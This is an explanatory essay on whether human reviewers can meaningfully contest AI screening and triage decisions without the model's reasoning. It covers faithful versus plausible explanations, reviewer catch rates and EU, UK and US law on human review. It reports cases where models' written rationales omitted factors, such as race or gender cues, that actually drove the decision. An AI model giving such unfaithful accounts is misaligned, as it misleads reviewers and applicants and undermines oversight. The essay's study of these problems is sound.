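# Whether human reviewers can meaningfully contest a model's decision without access to its reasoning

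## The reviewer's task and the kinds of access to a model's reasoning

Employers, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use machine-learning models to make decisions about people, and many of them have a human reviewer to catch the model's mistakes. The reviewer is whoever has the power to confirm or change a decision. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as an applicant, claimant or patient. How well the reviewer can do the job depends partly on what information, if any, comes with the model's decision.

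In a hypothetical case, a logistics company uses a language model to screen applications for a job in warehouse planning. One applicant has six years of experience, a good reference and a fourteen-month gap between her last two jobs. A reviewer in the personnel department opens her file and finds her CV, her cover letter, the job advertisement and the model's one-word decision, "reject". The reviewer must either let the rejection stand or send the applicant on to an interview.

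The model here does screening, deciding who passes to the next stage. Other models do triage, sorting cases by urgency or risk so that staff know whom to attend to first. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that scores head scans for the probability of a haemorrhage, with a senior radiologist to audit the results. An error in screening shuts someone out, while an error in triage usually leaves someone waiting. A review is of little use to a patient if the wait has already harmed them.

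A reviewer can overrule a decision by replacing it with a different one, but contesting it requires giving grounds for thinking it wrong so that it is reconsidered. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving the person affected enough information to serve as a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked. The paper distinguishes this from recourse, which is advice on getting a better result next time. For example, "With one more internship you would have reached the interview" helps an applicant plan, but gives neither the applicant nor a reviewer a reason to think the rejection was a mistake. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026), recourse assumes the decision is correct, while contesting starts from the suspicion that it is not.

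Reviewers also work at two points in the process. Some check decisions before they take effect, which Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight when it involves halting or changing single outputs before harm occurs. Others hear appeals after the rejection letter has gone out. EU data protection law provides for both human intervention and a right to contest. A reviewer who checks decisions beforehand may face every rejection in the queue, with only the file to go on. On appeal, the reviewer sees only the people who objected, but also has their own accounts. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations from a workshop on AI in US government, includes a right to present relevant factors that the automated process left out. The applicant in the warehouse case could use an appeal to explain that she spent the fourteen months running the stockroom of a family business, which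 the first reviewer could not have learned from the file.

### What makes a rejection wrong

A reviewer who is looking for wrong decisions needs a standard of wrongness, and there are two candidates. Freiesleben and colleagues define both. Let *y* be the thing the employer really wants to know, with *y* = 1 if the applicant would do the job well and *y* = 0 if not. The normatively correct decision simply matches *y*. But nobody can observe *y* at the time, so the employer has to work from features *x*, such as years of experience, and accept some risk of error. The employer sets a threshold τ, and the epistemically correct decision is to pass the applicant if

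P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*) > τ,

that is, if people with those features do the job well often enough. The model does not have the true probability, only an estimate learned from data. It may not have the true features either, since a CV can contain a mistake and software can misread a date. Its actual decision compares the estimated probability, given the recorded features, with the same τ.

The epistemic standard is much more useful for a reviewer. A rejected applicant never shows how well she would have done the job, so *y* stays unknown for the people whose cases are under review. But a reviewer with her file can at least try to find out whether it warrants the model's conclusion. It therefore makes sense to count a rejection as wrong when the applicant's file, correctly read, meets the employer's own standard. An applicant may also think the standard itself is unfair. That is a serious complaint,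 but a reviewer of individual cases usually has no power to act on it.

### Levels of access

The least a reviewer can get is the word "reject". An employer could supply much more, and the extra material varies in both source and length. The table gives invented examples for the warehouse application.

| Kind of access | What the reviewer might see |
|---|---|
| Decision or score alone | "Reject", or "41 out of 100, pass mark 55" |
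| Feature explanation | "Employment gap: −12. Years in planning: +6. With a gap under six months: interview." |
| Written rationale | "The candidate has relevant experience but lacks recent practice with the planning software in the advertisement." |
| Reasoning summary | "Compared the candidate's history with the requirements, considered the gap, and found the software experience insufficient." |
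| Raw chain of thought | "Six years in planning, fine. Software is an older version, probably transferable. Fourteen months unexplained. Only the top tenth go through. Not clearly top tenth. Reject." |
| Interpretability output | "Applicant is probably a mother returning to work" |

A score adds one useful fact to the decision, namely how close the case was. A feature explanation shows which inputs most affected the prediction, or which change would reverse it. The second kind is called a counterfactual explanation. Huang and Grote describe how an algorithm produces one by searching for an input that flips the output but is as similar as possible to the original. The algorithm only has to run the model repeatedly, without access to its internals, so the method needs few resources and works on almost any system.

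The next three rows all contain ordinary prose, so a reviewer could easily mistake one for another. The chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. A reasoning summary is a shorter text, often written by another model, that stands in for the trace. A rationale is a justification that the model writes with the decision or afterwards, and it need not draw on the trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared such texts in an experiment, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. All participants judged answers from DeepSeek R1. One group saw only the answer, another saw R1's raw trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. A fourth read a justification that a separate model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards, which could sound like R1's reasons even though V3 had not produced the answer.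 A fifth read arguments for and against the answer.

The reasoning text a reviewer can get depends heavily on who made the model. The leading developers usually provide summaries and withhold the raw trace. OpenAI does not expose its models' raw reasoning and returns a summary only if the customer asks for one. Google also offers summaries of the model's "raw thoughts", according to its developer guide, *Gemini thinking*. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent page for the Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and a different model writes the summary. Anthropic's newer models omit even the summary by default, so an employer who never turned summaries on has no reasoning text to give the reviewer or to produce on appeal months later. DeepSeek R1 does return its trace, and an employer who uses such a model can keep the trace with the file.

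The last row of the table differs from the others. An interpretability output describes a model's internal activity, and researchers obtain it by examining the model's computation rather than by asking the model to explain itself. As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that trains one copy of the model to put an activation into words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from those words alone. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes include details that are not in the text. With another method, researchers look for a direction in the activations that is associated with a particular attribute. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*,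 Karvonen and Marks (2025) located directions for race and gender in open models screening résumés, but did not do so for the commercial models in the study. Both methods require the activations, which a reviewer at a company that rents a model over the internet usually will not have.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the rationale in the warehouse case attributes the rejection to the applicant's software experience. Someone then reruns the application with the fourteen-month gap closed and nothing else changed, and the model passes it. The rationale is not faithful, meaning that it doesn't report what drove the decision, because it leaves out the gap.

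*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and an explanation can have either without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here.

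Nobody can check faithfulness directly, because the process that the explanation should match can't be observed. Researchers instead use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different things (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical one, which treats an explanation as faithful if reading it helps people predict what the model will do in similar cases. An observer sees the model's answer to one question, with or without the explanation, and then predicts its answer to a slightly altered question. A reader of the software rationale would wrongly predict that closing the gap changes nothing. Real cases of this sort include 63 résumés in Karvonen and Marks's study whose outcome flipped with race or gender cues that the model's written reasoning never mentioned.

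An explanation's faithfulness is separate from the decision's correctness. A model can correctly reject an unqualified applicant and give a false account of why. The false account matters little to that applicant, but the employer should worry about how the model will judge others. A model can also accurately report reasons that rest on a misread date. In that case, the faithful explanation helps the reviewer by directing them to the date.

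### Four outcomes and three rates

A review can end in four ways. The reviewer succeeds by upholding a correct decision or overruling a wrong one. If the reviewer upholds a wrong rejection, the applicant loses an interview she should have had. If the reviewer overrules a correct rejection, the company interviews someone who does not meet its standard.

Three rates summarise these outcomes over many cases:

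- The override rate is the share of all reviewed decisions that the reviewer overrules.
- The catch rate is the share of the model's wrong decisions that the reviewer overrules.
- The false override rate is the share of the model's right decisions that the reviewer overrules.

Suppose the logistics company receives 10,000 applications. The model rejects 2,000 of them, 200 wrongly and 1,800 rightly, and every rejection goes to a reviewer. (Some of the 8,000 that pass may also be mistakes, but the company can still catch those at the interview.) The reviewer overrules 60 rejections, an override rate of 3%. A careful reviewer who reads the files and finds 50 of the wrong rejections could produce that rate, but so could one who picks 60 files at random.

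| | Wrong rejections (200) | Right rejections (1,800) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer overrules | 50 | 10 |
| Careful reviewer upholds | 150 | 1,790 |
| Random reviewer overrules | about 6 | about 54 |
| Random reviewer upholds | about 194 | about 1,746 |

The careful reviewer has a catch rate of 25% and a false override rate of about 0.6%. The random reviewer has a rate of about 3% on both measures, because they choose which rejections to override without regard to whether the rejections were right. The company's log would show the same override rate for both reviewers.

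Overall accuracy is not a much better measure. A reviewer who rubber-stamps all 2,000 rejections, approving each without examining it, is correct 90% of the time because the model is. The careful reviewer is correct 92% of the time. However, a low catch rate does not prove rubber-stamping, because a reviewer can read every page and still show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation against available evidence.

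The override rate is popular because any case-management system can count overrides. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which rejections were wrong, which a company usually doesn't know because finding them is the reviewer's job. A company can get around this by adding cases with known wrong decisions, called seeded errors, to the queue and counting how many the reviewer overrules.

### Sensitivity and willingness to overrule

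Suppose the company gives reviewers a rationale to read, or uses cognitive forcing, which makes them commit to their own judgment before they see the model's. If the catch rate goes up, reviewers may have become better at telling wrong rejections from right ones, or they may just be overruling more rejections overall.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, keeps these possibilities apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. Its two quantities, as *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) sets them out, are sensitivity, written *d*′, which is the ability to distinguish signal from noise, and the criterion, which is the amount of evidence a person requires before acting. In the simplest version of the theory,

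*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate),

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The random reviewer scores 0 and the careful reviewer about 1.9.

If the careful reviewer keeps that sensitivity but demands less evidence before reversing a rejection, the catch rate can rise from 25% to 50%. The reviewer then rescues 100 applicants instead of 50, but also reverses about 56 right rejections instead of 10. If sensitivity rose to a *d*′ of about 2.5, the reviewer could rescue the same 100 and still reverse only 10 right rejections.

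Explanations can instead lower the threshold for accepting an answer. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. With the after-the-fact justification, acceptance rose to 74.0% and 58.0%. The gap widened, so the justification carried some information, but readers also accepted more of the errors that a reviewer is supposed to stop.

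A shift in willingness can still be useful. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that a lean towards accepting a model's advice improves results when the model is more accurate than the person, and can hurt when the person is more accurate. The consequences of each kind of mistake also matter. Forty-six needless interviews may be acceptable if fifty more applicants are rescued. But the company could have achieved the same result by telling its reviewers to be more lenient, without any explanation from the model.

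## What the law counts as meaningful human review

Legislators and regulators call for a reviewer who has the authority to change the outcome, is competent in the kind of decision at issue, and looks at the relevant information before confirming it. None of the laws covered here sets what share of a model's errors reviewers must catch. Legislators and regulators also seldom mention time, but the other conditions mean little without enough of it. The insurer Cigna, for example, has been sued over denials that doctors allegedly signed in seconds.

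None of these laws requires the reviewer to have the model's chain of thought. Several give the person affected by the decision a right to an explanation, but that is separate from the human review requirement, and a company can meet one and fail the other.

### The GDPR and token reviewers

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. One example in the regulation's preamble is online recruiting without any human intervention. A company may automate such decisions if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and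 contest the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues point out that the right to contest in Article 22(3) covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. This gives companies an incentive to add token human review. The logistics company could have a clerk confirm all 2,000 rejections, then claim that a human had decided and that Article 22 did not apply.

In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a case against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. The court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic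 role.

"All the relevant data" means the file and, on appeal, anything the applicant adds to it, but not the model's reasoning. A reviewer could meet this standard by comparing the CV with the job advertisement and forming her own view, even if all she had from the model was "reject". She probably could not meet it by reading only the model's rationale and finding it sensible.

### When a score is already the decision

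In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the score to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision, but the court disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

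The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a bank that did not know how the agency had produced the score, and the agency would have no duty to explain it to her.

A firm that sells applicant scores to employers could be in SCHUFA's position even if a recruiter at the employer is involved in the decision. How often recruiters depart from the score is then evidence of whether they simply follow it, although an override rate alone cannot show how carefully they read the files. An employer who wants to show that its recruiters do more than follow the score will need to document what else they looked at.

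SCHUFA helps to settle whose decision it is, and so who has to provide the review and the explanation. It has no bearing on how much of the model's reasoning a reviewer needs.

### The explanation owed to the person

In February 2025, the Court considered what that explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit rating from Dun & Bradstreet, according to CDBF's commentary on the ruling, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by failing to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", according to the press release of the Court (CJEU). It was still unclear what the company had to do to comply.

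Under paragraph 66 of the judgment, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the company must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that objects that the information is a trade secret must still give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

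For language models, the words "actually applied" come close to a requirement of faithfulness, which the rationale about the warehouse applicant's software experience would not meet. An employer who copies the model's rationale into rejection letters therefore takes a risk. The Court was dealing with a credit score, though, and did not consider how an employer could establish what a rented language model had done.

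The Court's suggestion about different data describes a counterfactual explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that this is enough, arguing that feature explanations alone cannot support the right to contest and that companies should not treat them as adequate compliance. In their reading, the GDPR arguably also entitles people to see the data recorded about them, submit facts the model did not use, and try alternative inputs. The first two would help a reviewer on appeal even if nobody could explain the model.

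The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, Parliament and Council were still negotiating them in August 2026, so Article 22 still applied as described.

### The EU AI Act

The GDPR does not specify what a reviewer needs, leaving that to guidelines and courts. The AI Act is more explicit, at least for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include tools for hiring and credit assessment. It splits the responsibility between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it.

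Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available";
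- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it.

The third item comes closer than anything else in the Act to giving reviewers the model's reasoning, but it still falls well short. A reviewer has to be able to interpret a score of 41 out of 100, which requires knowing the pass mark and how reliable scores near it are. A feature explanation or reasoning summary, if available, may count among the tools for doing this. But the article does not require a provider to supply a chain of thought, and its wording allows for systems that come with little explanation.

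The second item only requires the provider to enable reviewers to remain *aware* of automation bias. A warning in the user manual and an hour of training might achieve that without changing how often reviewers follow wrong recommendations. The legislators wrote a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, but not for hiring. With some exceptions for policing and migration, no one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

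Under Article 26, the logistics company, as the deployer, would have to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Support could reasonably include time, although the article does not mention it. The company would also have to tell applicants that it uses the system and keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 does not require the company to generate a reasoning trace, but if the logs include one, a reviewer who hears an appeal within that period could consult it.

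Under Article 86, anyone whom a decision affects significantly and, in their view, adversely has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right applies even if the decision is based only partly on the system's output, so it covers decisions in which a human reviewer took a real part, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover. Explaining the main elements of a decision is less demanding than explaining the model's reasoning, and a reviewer who made up her own mind could do it herself. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

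### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Most of this is not yet binding. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble cites late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than legislators had expected.

| Provision | Who must do what | Applies from |
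|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers support the AI literacy of their staff | 2 February 2025; softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Providers design systems so that people can oversee them | 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Article 26 | Deployers assign competent reviewers and inform the people affected | Same dates as Article 14 |
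| Article 86 | Deployers explain individual decisions on request | 2 August 2026, with the difficulty described below |

The National Law Review confirms that the December 2027 date applies to employment and credit systems. The later date would apply to the scan-scoring tool from the previous section if the tool is classed as high-risk because it is a medical device.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing it, so the Act's general starting date applies, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives as 2 August 2026. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Before then, an applicant invoking Article 86 can cite the general starting date, and the employer can reply that no hiring system is legally high-risk yet. The employer's argument seems stronger, but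 the text does not settle the question.

The Act also has an exemption for older systems. If a private company's high-risk system is already on the market or in use when the rules start to apply, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The logistics company could introduce its screening model in November 2027, leave the design alone and remain outside Articles 14 and 26 indefinitely. Public authorities and their providers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

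Until then, Article 4 is the AI Act's only general duty on the training of reviewers, and the Omnibus weakened it. The new wording, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, requires measures to support AI literacy but exempts companies from guaranteeing any specific level of it. For now, EU employers must look mainly to the GDPR to judge whether their human review is adequate.

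### The United Kingdom

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also made it easier for companies to automate significant decisions, though it kept tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. But companies must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them make representations, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result.

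The Act does not list what a reviewer must have in front of them. In earlier guidance on AI and data protection, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, said that reviewers should have real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They should also weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other relevant factors into account. This standard of independent judgment requires the inputs and an understanding of the output, but not an account of how the model got from one to the other.

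### Hiring and insurance rules in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, and its rules differ by state and sector. Health insurance rules are the strictest about who the reviewer must be. Since January 2025, California has prohibited health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans within the public programme for older Americans, also require a health professional with relevant expertise to review a denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it.

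These rules hardly depend on the model. The physician has to decide from the records whether this patient needs this treatment, and would not have to read the model's reasoning. A physician who had that reasoning but skipped the patient's history would violate the California rule.

California's privacy regulations cover hiring and other significant decisions. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using automated tools have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. Those rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business is exempt from them if a person who knows how to interpret and use the output analyses it together with any other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Unlike the insurance physician, this reviewer must understand the output, but still doesn't need the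 reasoning behind it.

Colorado's broader AI act, passed in 2024, provided for an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed it in 2025, before it took effect. An employer in Colorado should therefore work from the current text rather than the many summaries of the 2024 version.

### The case for a right to contest

In 2021, the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued for a right to contest AI decisions. American proposals had until then largely relied on audits and impact assessments rather than giving individuals such a right. Kaminski and Urban start from the principle that people should be able to challenge decisions that significantly affect them, which they consider central to the rule of law. They see merit in applying it to private companies as well as governments.

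Kaminski and Urban answer the concern that individual hearings are too slow and expensive for systems that make thousands of decisions a day by pointing to companies that already handle disputes in bulk. American credit card holders can dispute a charge with the card issuer under a federal statute. Online platforms process copyright complaints and objections to them, and search engines in Europe rule on requests to remove links about a person. These procedures vary in quality, but they show that private companies can handle challenges at scale and that the design of the process matters. People also need notice, because they can't contest a decision if they don't know that a machine made it or what it was based on.

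Freiesleben and colleagues take up Kaminski and Urban's complaint that the right to contest is "barely articulated" in the GDPR. The regulation gives a company one month, extendable by two more, to respond to a request, but Article 22 does not specify how the review should proceed or when the reviewer must change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that fuller rights would be costly and could expose proprietary information, but they add that if a company cannot support contestation, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision at all.

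### Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks much of this legislation makes matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, others insist that officials keep their discretion, and others demand that human input be meaningful. Green argues on empirical grounds that people generally cannot do what these policies expect. They defer to bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations do not reliably help. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use, and that when it does harm, the blame falls on the front-line official who failed to stop it rather than on the agency or the vendor.

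Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm in a decision, an agency would have to justify doing so and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. None of the laws above requires such evidence about reviewers before a hiring model is used. Article 14 is especially open to this objection because a provider could enable everything on its list and the reviewers could still miss nearly every wrong rejection.

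Defenders of human review can reply that Green's evidence mostly concerns people who watch over a model's recommendations, whereas a reviewer on appeal has a different job. The applicant who explains that she spent fourteen months running a stockroom gives the reviewer a fact the model lacked, and the reviewer can act on it without detecting a flaw in the model. The California insurance rule also avoids the need to detect a flaw, because it makes a physician decide the medical question afresh. This reply is persuasive, but only if applicants learn that there is something to contest, they appeal, and the reviewer really does start again.

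Another reply is that people are owed a hearing even if it corrects few errors. Abiri (2026) develops a view of this sort in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, though without addressing Green. Abiri argues that people judge power partly by whether they can understand the reasons for it and get a "credible second look", so an accurate system without these can still seem arbitrary to those it governs. Where explaining individual decisions is infeasible, Abiri would accept published principles, short letters with plain reasons and a predictable route to a responsive review instead. The review should be impartial, with published timelines, access for the reviewers and remedies that correct the rules as well as the individual outcome.

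But Abiri also gives Green some support. Companies that imitate courts, as Meta did with its Oversight Board for content decisions, can use their power less arbitrarily without showing why they should hold it. And a second review is credible only if it can change the result. If an employer's reviewers uphold wrong rejections as readily as right ones, a courteous letter and a published timeline make the process more acceptable to applicants but no better at finding mistakes, which is what Green fears. Whether a given review has this problem is an empirical question, and an employer can comply with every statute in this section without answering it.

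## Grounds for overruling a decision without the model's reasoning

A reviewer who wants to overrule the warehouse rejection needs a reason that the employer would have to accept by its own standard. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can supply one without the model's reasoning. A reviewer can also experiment by changing the file and rerunning the model. But a sound reason may still be too weak to justify overruling a model that is rarely wrong, so the reviewer has to judge how strong the evidence is.

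### Wrong facts, rival models and missing facts

By the standard in Section 1, a rejection is wrong if the applicant's chance of doing the job well, given her true features, is above the employer's threshold τ. The model can make this error because it uses recorded features and an estimated probability, either of which may be wrong. Even if both were perfect, it could reject someone who would have done the job well, because the features may leave out something important.

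The simplest ground for reversal is a factual error in the model's input. Suppose a job applicant scores 41 against a pass mark of 55, and the reviewer finds that the software that reads CVs recorded her six years in planning as six months. The reviewer corrects the entry and reruns the application, and the score rises to 63. To defend the rejection, the employer would have to dispute the accuracy of the model it relies on.

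For this, the reviewer needs to see what the model received and needs permission to run it on other inputs, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access. Someone who has only the original CV could read it carefully and never find the error, because the error is in the software's copy. Huang and Grote recommend confirming the record with the person concerned. In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant's recorded debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the figure is out of date. A counterfactual explanation might mention the ratio and so alert her, but it could just as easily mention something else.

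A rejection may also depend on an arbitrary choice that the developer made in training. Developers have to pick settings such as the random seed, often with no reason to prefer one value to another. If they retrain the model with different choices, they can get one that is just as accurate overall but disagrees about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Suppose the company trains ten such models, and seven reject the applicant while three pass her. Seven are wrong if she should be passed and three are wrong if she should be rejected, so at least three in ten get her case wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that the probability that a randomly drawn model errs on a person is at least the share of models that reject the person or the share that pass them, whichever is smaller.

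That 30% describes models drawn at random from the training process, not the chance that this particular rejection is wrong. Even if all ten models agreed, the decision could still be wrong, since models trained on the same flawed data can all make the same mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues nevertheless count multiplicity among the grounds for reversal, because the employer has no basis for preferring the model that happened to reject her. A seven-to-three split seems to justify deciding the case afresh, but it only weakly supports passing her without further review.

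An employer who rents a language model can't retrain it, and other companies' models are a poor substitute because the theorem covers only models from the same training process and scores from different models may not be comparable. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four open-weight language models both score résumés out of 100 and make shortlisting decisions. The cutoff that best matched a model's scores to its own decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so one model could shortlist a candidate it scored at 60 while another rejected a candidate with the same score.

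The remaining ground is overruling evidence, meaning facts the model never had that would change its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces drafts and a version history. The warehouse applicant could likewise produce a letter confirming that she spent the fourteen months running a stockroom, without having to show that the model misjudged her CV.

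The argument for accepting such evidence rests on the principle of total evidence, under which beliefs should take account of all available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues add a theorem that an ideal decision-maker makes no more errors, on average, with extra evidence than without it. If all errors count equally, this holds only when the decision threshold τ is 0.5. Suppose an employer interviews anyone with more than a 20% chance of doing the job well, and 100 applicants each have a 15% chance. It rejects them all and misses 15 good workers. New evidence then shows that 50 of them have a 30% chance and the rest have none. The employer now interviews those 50, 35 of them needlessly, so errors rise from 15 to 35. But a 20% threshold treats missing a good worker as four times as bad as a needless interview. With errors weighted that way, the employer's losses fall from 60 to 35, so the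 extra evidence did help.

In practice, nobody has a model that can calculate how much a letter about a stockroom should change the probability, so the applicant has to argue that it matters and the reviewer has to decide whether she is right. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation, and think employers should be most open to it when the model performs poorly or its prediction for the case is uncertain.

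### Whether explanations expose errors

In 2018, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Solon Barocas gave feature explanations a larger role in contesting decisions, arguing that people can find errors by comparing an explanation with their own intuitions. For instance, a borrower who learns that a bank's model favours applicants who ask for larger loans can see that something is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues found a case like this in a decision tree they trained on German credit data. It rejected an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382.

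They accept that the model has gone wrong in such a case, but deny that this shows the refusal was wrong. In a simplified version of one of their counterexamples, each applicant is described by a single number *x* between 0 and 1, which is also their true chance of doing the job well. The employer should pass everyone above 0.5. For people below 0.5, however, the model estimates the chance as 2*x*. Someone at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is rejected, while a very similar applicant at 0.26 gets 0.52 and passes. It is intuitive, and correct, that the two deserve the same decision, but the model's mistake was to pass the applicant at 0.26, and it was right to reject the one at 0.2.

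The same problem affects LIME, a method that fits a straight line to the model's outputs on slightly altered versions of a case. The line shows whether each feature raises or lowers the score. In the counterexample, the model's estimate for people above 0.5 is 2 − 2*x*, which falls as applicants get better. LIME would show this slope to an applicant at 0.6, even though the model correctly passes everyone from 0.5 to 0.7. A slope in the wrong direction proves only that some nearby estimates are wrong, and the decisions may all be correct.

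Anchors, a third method, looks for conditions that almost guarantee the decision in similar cases, such as "if the gap is over a year and the software is older, reject". A reviewer might believe that six years in planning is always enough for an interview. If she is right, the model must be making mistakes wherever her rule and the anchor both apply. Freiesleben and colleagues again conclude that the error lies somewhere near the applicant's case, but their counterexample concerns a person who falls just outside the reviewer's rule. If a correct rule covers the applicant herself, that rule alone shows that the rejection is wrong, and the reviewer doesn't need the anchor.

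These results are logically convincing, but they set a high standard, because a reviewer can have good reason to reopen a case before she can prove the decision wrong. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. An odd explanation may justify a review, but it is weak evidence because most models err somewhere, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out.

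An explanation is more useful when it shows which missing fact matters. Huang and Grote describe a hospital model that predicts a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the explanation, the prediction would change if he ate meat. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, so the pattern makes sense for most people, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. He can see from the explanation that his diagnosis is relevant if he or someone helping him knows enough medicine to make the connection, though the explanation doesn't prove the prediction wrong. User studies would have to measure how often real reviewers make such connections.

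### Probing the model from outside

A reviewer can find out what affects a decision by changing one input, rerunning the model and comparing the results. In Section 1, closing the warehouse applicant's fourteen-month gap was enough to make the model pass her. The rejection could still be right, since an employer may reasonably care about recent practice. But the reviewer now knows to ask about the gap, and the applicant can tell the reviewer about the stockroom.

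An employer that supplies a single counterfactual can pick a harmless one, such as "with a doctorate you would have reached the interview". Huang and Grote therefore want the decision subject to choose several queries. A caseworker would help choose them, since people often don't know which of their circumstances are relevant.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, works out a similar proposal in more detail under the name of counterfactual interrogation. A rejected applicant would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system, and could then submit up to 50 altered applications. The employer would have to run them on the model version that made the original decision. Any of the following would give grounds for appeal:

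- a change that should not matter reverses the decision;
- it moves the applicant by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 if she was already close to the threshold;
- at least three changes have effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination.

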